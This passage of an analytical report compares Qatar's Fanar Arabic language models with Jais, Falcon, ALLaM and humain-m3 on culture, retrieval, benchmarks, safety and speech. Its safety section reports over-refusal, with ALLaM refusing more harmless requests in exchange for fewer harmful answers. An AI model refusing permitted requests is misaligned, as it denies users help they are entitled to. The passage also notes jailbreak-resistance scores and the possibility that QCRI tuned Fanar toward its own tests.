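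The other reply is that the people who shaped Fanar came from across the region. Abbas and colleagues reported in 2025 that 40 to 250 annotators worked on the first version at different stages, most of them Arabic speakers "from various locations", and they thanked volunteers in several Arab countries. Testers could mark an answer as culturally misaligned. Their involvement makes it less likely that Fanar reflects only the views of a few engineers in Doha. However, combining many people's ratings into one score hides their disagreements, and the correlation of 0.64 among FanarGuard's annotators suggests that these were considerable.

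QCRI could publish FanarGuard's results by country and religion. It has already produced a similar breakdown for Oryx's image-understanding model, using ten pictures from each of 20 Arab countries and questions reviewed by about 30 dialect experts. The model answered 48% of the questions correctly in Arabic, and QCRI could see which countries it handled relatively well. Outside testing of the text models would also help. The Arab Center for Research and Policy Studies tested the first version on its own benchmarks, but it was not fully independent because QCRI counts it among the project's partners.

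### Pictures

Abbas and colleagues divide cultural alignment in images into a problem of knowledge and a problem of preference. An image model has a knowledge problem if it cannot draw the Museum of Islamic Art in Doha because it was trained on too few pictures of the museum. It has a preference problem if it can draw a woman in a hijab but almost never does so unless the user asks. The first version of Fanar used Stable Cascade, an open image model that drew "American children playing basketball" in more detail than Qatari children doing the same.

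To address the knowledge problem, QCRI drew up a four-layer taxonomy of more than 5,000 visual concepts. One path goes from food and drink to beverages, then Pakistan, then falooda, a cold dessert drink. It collected about 200,000 captioned images for these concepts and kept the better half. The team fine-tuned a separate model on each source of images, asked users to score the results, and averaged the weights of the best models.

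QCRI wrote rules of the form "A should B" or "A should not B", such as "Muslims should not drink alcohol", because more data would not solve the preference problem. For each rule, the team wrote a neutral prompt, a prompt that followed the rule and a prompt that broke it. For the alcohol rule, the neutral prompt might describe Muslims at dinner, and the other two would add whether they were drinking alcohol. Stable Cascade generated a picture from each prompt. The team then used DPO to train it to favour the rule-following picture over the rule-breaking one when given only the neutral prompt. This changes what the model draws when a user doesn't specify whether the rule is followed. Its pictures show Muslims following the rule, although Muslims do not always do so.

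Fanar 2.0 uses FLUX.1-schnell instead. QCRI expanded the taxonomy into more than 23,000 search terms, downloaded over two million images from Google Images and Flickr, and kept about 480,000. The overview in the 2026 report says the new model was trained with DPO, but the report's description of the method mentions only fine-tuning and a program that rewrites prompts. This program adds detail and "enforces culturally aligned constraints" before the model generates an image.

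QCRI tested five models on 1,000 prompts about life in Qatar and the wider Arab and Islamic world. Google's Gemini scored each picture from 0 to 100 on 12 criteria, including modesty of dress and accuracy of Islamic context:

| Image model | Overall | Cultural compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Fanar 1.0 | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, unmodified | 78.3 | 78.9 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 84.1 | 78.6 |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 92.6 | 85.2 |
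| Fanar 2.0 | 83.8 | 85.5 |

Fanar 2.0 scored almost seven points higher on culture than unmodified FLUX, so QCRI's work clearly had an effect, at least by Gemini's scoring. It beat ChatGPT on culture by only a third of a point, and ChatGPT scored far higher overall, partly because it is much better at following instructions and writing legible text. The first Fanar model scored lower on culture than unmodified FLUX.

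The idea of culture behind these scores leans towards the Gulf. Abbas and colleagues cite as evidence of success that Fanar more reliably shows men in the thobe and ghutra, the long robe and headcloth of the Gulf, when a prompt involves people in Arab settings. That is a reasonable default for Doha, but few men in Beirut or Tunis dress this way. A sample record from the training data also lists "Traditional Gulf Arab attire" under the heading "islamic", although most Muslims live outside the Gulf and wear other clothes.

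### Looking things up

Fanar's answers need to be accurate as well as culturally appropriate. Testers disliked about 13% of Fanar Star's answers, mostly because of factual errors. To address these errors, QCRI used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant documents and the model answers from them.

The first version had four such services. The one for Islamic questions worked as follows:

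1. QCRI divided a curated collection of Islamic texts into passages of up to 2,048 tokens. Neighbouring passages overlapped by 50 tokens, and the cuts fell at natural breaks such as the ends of paragraphs.
2. When a question arrived, a search by meaning found up to 20 passages that were similar enough to it.
3. A second model ranked these by relevance and kept the best four.
4. The system dropped any text that would not fit in the language model's input.
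5. Fanar received the question and the passages, with an instruction to answer from them.

The recency service handled questions such as today's weather in Doha. Fanar Prime turned the question into a search query, summarised the results and named the source. A biography service did the same for questions about well-known people. Users could also switch on an attribution service, which compared a finished answer with sources such as Wikipedia, corrected it where necessary and added references. Of these three services, QCRI lists only the recency service as retained in Fanar 2.0.

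### Fanar-Sadiq

A single procedure did not suit every religious question. A language model writing from four passages may misquote a verse or make arithmetic errors when dividing an estate. *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026) describes the replacement, which sorts questions into nine types and gives each type its own tools.

For questions of Islamic law, Fanar-Sadiq searches more than two million documents and presents the ruling, evidence and explanation separately, with citations. Other tools look up Quranic verses, supplications and more than 51,000 hadith, which are reports of the Prophet Muhammad's words and deeds. Programs that apply fixed rules handle questions about zakat, inheritance, calendar dates and prayer times. In a test on 705 real questions, the classifier that sorts questions by type was right 90% of the time. Misclassified questions go to the wrong tool, although a general search may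 still produce a usable answer.

Misquoting the Quran is serious for Muslims, who regard its wording as the word of God. QCRI had left Quranic verses out of Fanar's training data, but user logs showed that the model quoted them anyway, perhaps because Gemma had already learned them. The team therefore trained Fanar-27B to put markers around any verse it quotes. A program then matches the marked quotation to an authoritative text, even if some words are wrong, and replaces it with the correct version. This corrects the wording, but the verse may still be the wrong one for the question. Checks on hadith are less developed, and *Fanar-Sadiq* identifies them as an area for improvement.

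The same paper describes plans to cover more schools of Islamic law, which can give different answers to the same question. If a man dies leaving only a daughter and a brother, the main Sunni schools give each of them half of the estate, whereas Twelver Shia law gives the daughter everything. Abbas and colleagues say that Fanar's inheritance calculator handles "residuary allocations" and "proportional adjustments", terms that suggest Sunni rules, but they do not name a school. If it does use Sunni rules, a Shia user could receive a correct calculation under rules that their own school rejects. Fanar-Sadiq already serves the websites IslamWeb and IslamOnline and has processed millions of questions.

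## How Fanar compares with Jais, Falcon and ALLaM

Jais and Falcon are Arabic models from Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates, and ALLaM is one from Saudi Arabia. All three developers released new Arabic models in September or October 2026. QCRI's latest comparison, from March 2026, predates these releases and leaves out Falcon altogether.

### The three rivals

Jais was the first of the three to be released as an Arabic model. The Abu Dhabi technology group G42 launched the first version, with 13 billion parameters, in August 2023, according to Reuters' *UAE's G42 launches open source Arabic language AI model* (2023). A family of 20 models followed, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The developers trained some from scratch and adapted others from Meta's Llama 2, according to Hugging Face's *Jais Family Model Card*.

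G42's subsidiary Inception, the American chipmaker Cerebras and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi trained Jais 2, a 70-billion-parameter model, from scratch. MBZUAI (2025) announced it on 9 December 2025, the day QCRI launched Fanar 2.0. Its training text included 600 billion Arabic tokens, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches largest Arabic AI model; here's what Jais 2 can do* (2025), while QCRI's collection has about 410 billion.

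Jais 3 followed in October 2026. It has six open language models with between 900 million and 375 billion parameters, plus a speech model, according to Emarat Al Youm's *«جيس 3».. منظومة ذكاء اصطناعي للكلام والكتابة والوكلاء بـ «العربية»* (2026). All of them build on K2 Horizon, a family of general models MBZUAI released a month earlier. *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models* (Combs, 2026) describes K2 Horizon as "fully open", which usually means the developers publish their training data and code as well as the weights.

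The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research institute in Abu Dhabi, developed Falcon as a general model and later adapted it to Arabic. *Adapting Falcon3-7B Language Model for Arabic* (Boussaha, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2025) describes an adaptation that used only text originally written in Arabic, whereas 12% of QCRI's Arabic collection was machine-translated. In January 2026 TII released Falcon-H1-Arabic in versions with 3, 7 and 34 billion parameters.

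The newest version, Falcon-Emirati, has 7 billion parameters and specialises in the Emirati dialect. TII trained it on Emirati writing, MSA texts about Emirati heritage, and synthetic examples, according to Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026). Fanar has a broader aim, since QCRI wants a single model to serve speakers of many dialects.

ALLaM belongs to Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. Abbas and colleagues tested a preview of ALLaM's second version, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters trained from scratch.

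Humain's newest Arabic model, humain-m3, has a different name and origin from ALLaM. HUMAIN (2026) says it commissioned the model from MiniMax, a Chinese company, which "delivered" it. Wang (2026), in *大模型出海有新模式！沙特基于MiniMax底座，打造本土阿拉伯语大模型*, instead credits Humain's own team with adapting MiniMax's open model. Humain-m3 has 428 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. Its training included more than a trillion tokens of Arabic. It is still a research preview. Humain plans to publish the weights under MiniMax's licence after further safety training, according to MENA Startup Digest's *HUMAIN Launches 428B-Parameter Arabic AI Model With Minimax* (2026).

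If Humain's account is right, Fanar is more of a national product than humain-m3, because QCRI's staff did the further training on Google's model. Jais 3 and Falcon are more independent than either, since their base models also come from Abu Dhabi. Saudi Arabia may care less about this kind of independence. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) describes the country as deepening its AI ties with China while pursuing large partnerships with American companies.

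### The first generation against ALLaM

In its first report, QCRI called Fanar Star and Fanar Prime "best in the class" among models of similar size. ALLaM-7B is a good check on that claim, because it has slightly fewer parameters than Fanar Prime and the 2026 report tests both.

ALLaM and Prime each did better on some tests. ALLaM scored 70.0% on ArabicMMLU to Prime's 67.4%, and led by 11 points on Nahw-MCQ, a test of Arabic grammar, and by 14 on AraLingBench, which covers the language more broadly. Prime did better at reading passages in Arabic dialects (83.3% to 77.2%) and on the English exam MMLU (71.3% to 63.8%). QCRI may still have been right when it made the claim, since it later tested the second version of ALLaM.

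The models ranked differently on the invented-word test by Alakeel and colleagues, where Prime scored well ahead of ALLaM. A model can evidently answer grammar questions well but still be bad at forming unfamiliar words.

### Fanar-27B against Jais 2 and ALLaM

The table gives results from the 2026 report. It includes Karnak, a model from Egypt's Applied Innovation Center that builds on Alibaba's Qwen, because Karnak often scored highest. All figures are percentages except those for cultural alignment, which are grades from AI judges.

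| Test | Fanar-27B | Jais 2 (70B) | ALLaM (7B) | Karnak (40B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArabicMMLU | 74.7 | 79.0 | 70.0 | 81.2 |
| MMMLU, translated into Arabic | 67.4 | 69.0 | 57.2 | 77.8 |
| Nahw-MCQ, grammar | 46.9 | 53.1 | 51.3 | 46.1 |
| AraLingBench, Arabic language | 68.7 | 77.3 | 74.7 | 74.0 |
| Belebele, reading in dialects | 86.8 | 86.7 | 77.2 | 85.3 |
| PIQA in Egyptian, everyday reasoning | 68.1 | 66.2 | 63.8 | 61.6 |
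| MMLU in Egyptian, academic knowledge | 66.0 | 72.3 | 64.3 | 72.4 |
| ACVA, Arab culture and values | 82.7 | 76.3 | 76.8 | 81.0 |
| PalmX, Arab culture | 72.7 | 75.7 | 67.5 | 75.1 |
| PalmX, Islamic culture | 85.4 | 89.0 | 84.6 | 86.0 |
| Cultural alignment (QCRI's own test) | 4.32 | 3.30 | 4.10 | 3.26 |
| MMLU, English | 78.9 | 73.9 | 63.8 | 82.4 |
| MATH500, mathematics | 81.0 | 70.2 | 21.0 | 85.8 |

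Jais 2 does better than Fanar on knowledge questions in Arabic, as one might expect of a model with 2.6 times as many parameters. Fanar does better in English and mathematics, probably because Gemma was already strong in both. However, Fanar looks weaker when compared with general models. Of the 30 competition problems in AIME24, Fanar solved 7 and Jais 2 solved 5, while Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which is only slightly larger than Fanar, solved 23.

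Abbas and colleagues call Fanar the best model in its size range on most of the Arabic tests and attribute the higher scores of Jais 2, Llama and Karnak to greater capacity. This explanation fits Jais 2 better than Karnak. Karnak comes from a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, while Fanar uses all 27 billion of its own. Karnak therefore probably does much less computation per word than Fanar, yet it scored 6.5 points higher on ArabicMMLU and ten points higher on MMMLU.

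Fanar leads Jais 2 by only 0.14 points on Belebele in dialect, which is negligible. Its lead is larger on everyday reasoning in Egyptian, and it also ranks first in Levantine. On Egyptian and Levantine questions that require academic knowledge, Jais 2 and Karnak beat it by six or seven points. Fanar seems to handle the dialects well but to have less factual knowledge than those two models.

ALLaM's results on grammar are harder to explain by size, because it has about a quarter of Fanar's parameters. Its lead on AraLingBench could be partly luck, since the test has only 150 questions and the lead is nine. Nahw-MCQ is firmer evidence because QCRI built it from about 5,000 questions on an educational website, and a linguist checked them. QCRI deserves credit for publishing a test of its own on which a smaller model beat Fanar.

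### Tests that QCRI wrote

Fanar did much better on Almieyar, another of QCRI's tests, which has around 1,000 questions on five aspects of Arabic. It led in four of them, by margins that ranged from one point in pragmatics, the use of language in context, to 16 points in phonology and spelling. Abbas and colleagues say that Fanar had the top score in all five, but in their own table it scored 67.7% on morphology, the structure of words, and Llama 3.3 scored 77.2%.

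The phonology result deserves some suspicion. Only the older Fanar Prime came within 20 points of Fanar-27B, and it beat models eight times its size. The result may reflect a real strength of QCRI's training data, or QCRI's test questions may resemble that data more closely than they resemble ordinary Arabic.

Whether Fanar does better or worse than ALLaM on Arabic grammar also depends on which of the two QCRI tests is used. Fanar scored 82.7% to ALLaM's 71.4% on Almieyar's syntax questions, but ALLaM led on Nahw-MCQ. This may be because Nahw covers only the formal grammar of MSA, while Almieyar also draws on about 20 dialects.

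The tests of culture have similar problems. Fanar-27B scored highest on QCRI's internal test of cultural alignment, but QCRI ran that test after each stage of training and could keep adjusting the model until it did well. ALLaM's score is more informative because Humain presumably never saw the questions. ALLaM came close to Fanar-27B and beat every other model, including Fanar Prime. This suggests that the test measures a quality that Saudi developers also wanted, although Jais 2, another Gulf model, scored poorly.

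PalmX derives 4,000 of its 5,000 questions on Arab culture from a collection called Palm, which QCRI also used to train Fanar. Fanar may therefore have learned some of the relevant facts from the same source as the test, but Jais 2 still outscored it by three points. On Islamic culture, Llama 3.3 also beat Fanar, by 1.4 points, without any special training in the subject. The Fanar app may answer religious questions better than this result implies, because the platform sends them to Fanar-Sadiq.

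Fanar's best result on an outside test of culture is on ACVA, where it came first, 1.7 points ahead of Karnak and about six points ahead of Jais 2 and ALLaM. This is the strongest evidence that QCRI's cultural training worked better than its rivals'.

Some of the scores may partly reflect preparation for tests in general. The team put Wikipedia facts into multiple-choice form when training the first models, and for Fanar 2.0 it used public test results to find weaknesses and choose new training data. This is sensible, and other developers probably do it too, but it makes a small lead on a familiar test less impressive.

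Some scores may also reflect technical errors. Qwen3-32B scored 26.6% on AraLingBench, about what random guessing would score, although it came second on Almieyar's syntax questions. The low score is more likely to come from the testing software misreading Qwen's answers than from a near-total lack of ability.

### Safety

Abbas and colleagues measured safety with aiXamine, a suite of 46 tests in nine areas. Fanar came second of nine models with 72.6 out of 100, behind Llama 3.3 with 74.0. ALLaM scored 71.0 and Jais 2 scored 70.0.

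QCRI also built aiXamine. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) has seven authors, four of whom also co-wrote a Fanar report, and the aiXamine team helped with Fanar's safety evaluation. Most of the suite's questions come from other groups' public datasets, which limits how far QCRI could favour its own model, but the aiXamine evaluation was not an outside audit.

The overall score also hides Fanar's weakness in safety and alignment, an area that mainly tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. Fanar had the lowest score of the nine models in this area (86.5), and ALLaM had the highest (98.1). ALLaM also resisted jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules, much better than Fanar (81.6 to 59.7), although Fanar came second. But Fanar was the least likely to refuse harmless requests, scoring 94.7 to ALLaM's 84.1.

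These results are consistent with *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), which tested more than 120 models and found that those with stronger safety training tend to refuse more harmless requests. ALLaM's developers seem to have accepted more unnecessary refusals in return for fewer harmful answers. ALLaM could therefore suit a service for children, while Fanar's balance could suit a researcher who asks about sensitive subjects.

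Fanar's rank depends on weighting all nine areas equally. If safety and alignment counted twice, Fanar's average would be 74.0 and AceGPT-v2-32B, an Arabic model built on Llama, would overtake it with 74.3. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues likewise found that changing the weights seldom moves a model between broad tiers but can reorder models within a tier.

The suite's datasets are mostly in English, so the scores are weak evidence of how models handle harmful requests in Arabic. The scores also cover only the language model. Fanar's public platform adds FanarGuard, which may block some answers that the model alone would give.

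### Falcon and the newest models

The best available comparison with Falcon uses the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models on a common suite of tests. Fanar-27B scored 69.4% on the second version of the suite in QCRI's own run. TII says in *UAE-built Arabic AI model outperforms systems twice its size* that its 34-billion-parameter model ranks first on the leaderboard, and *UAE-Built Falcon-H1 Arabic Leads LLM Benchmarks* gives the model's accuracy as 75.36%. That figure is probably the average on the same suite, in which case Falcon leads Fanar by about six points with only a quarter more parameters.

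The gap is approximate because QCRI and TII may have run the tests differently. QCRI also recorded 77.4% for Karnak on the suite, which would put that model above Falcon.

Falcon-Emirati scored 84.83% on Alyah, a test of the Emirati dialect that includes everyday speech, figurative expressions and poetry. Al Bayan reports that it beat every open model TII tested. A specialised model like this may well serve Emiratis better than Fanar does, but repeating the work for every Arab country would be expensive.

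How Fanar compares with the leading commercial models is less clear, because QCRI's main tables include only open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 did far better than Fanar Prime on the invented-word test, but both models are now old. Humain says humain-m3 had the highest average of the frontier models it tested, scoring 89.37% across seven Arabic tests and ranking first on five of them. A 27-billion-parameter model from 2025 is unlikely to match this, although the average is not directly comparable with QCRI's figures, which come from different tests.

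Fanar needs much less memory than Humain-m3, the largest of its new rivals. At two bytes per parameter, Fanar's weights take up about 54 gigabytes and fit on a single H100 chip, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. Humain-m3 would need about 856 gigabytes, or at least eleven H100s, even though it does slightly less computation per token. A hospital or ministry that wants a private system could therefore run Fanar on far cheaper equipment. Jais 3 could weaken this advantage because it also comes in small sizes. According to Emarat Al Youm, its small and medium models beat the open models that the developers chose for comparison.

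### Speech

All three Gulf states' efforts now extend beyond text, but only Fanar and the UAE's two projects have published details of comparable speech systems. QCRI tested its speech recogniser for long recordings on a benchmark it made from about 20 hours of audio. It made fewer errors than OpenAI's Whisper or Google's Gemini in Modern Standard Arabic, but in dialect it was about level with Whisper and behind Gemini. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that their older system for short recordings also handles dialect better than the new one.

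The speech model in Jais 3 covers the dialects of 19 Arab countries. It can identify a speaker's dialect, add short vowels to the transcript, and follow a speaker who switches between Arabic and English or French. TII's Falcon-ASR focuses on Modern Standard and Emirati Arabic, and also handles four European languages. In TII's tests on Emirati speech, it beat a general model almost 20 times its size. QCRI and TII used different recordings, so their results can't be used to determine which system is better.

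### Access and use

Most of these models are free to download, but the conditions vary. Jais had an earlier mismatch like the one between Fanar's Apache licence and Google's terms. OSAI Index's *Jais* lists an older 70-billion-parameter version under Apache 2.0, although its base, Llama 2, came with Meta's own licence. Users also had to accept a consent form before downloading the weights.

In 2023, TII advertised that Falcon ranked first among open models on Hugging Face. By 2025, Falcon had fallen out of the top 500 and had far fewer users than Meta and other rivals, according to Gulf News' *UAE's Falcon Arabic AI model to outcompete Middle East rivals*.

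Many people use Fanar for religious questions. QCRI counts millions of questions to Fanar-Sadiq, Fanar's religious service, including those sent through IslamWeb and IslamOnline, two established websites with their own readers. The count doesn't include the general chat app, where Fanar competes more directly with the large international models.
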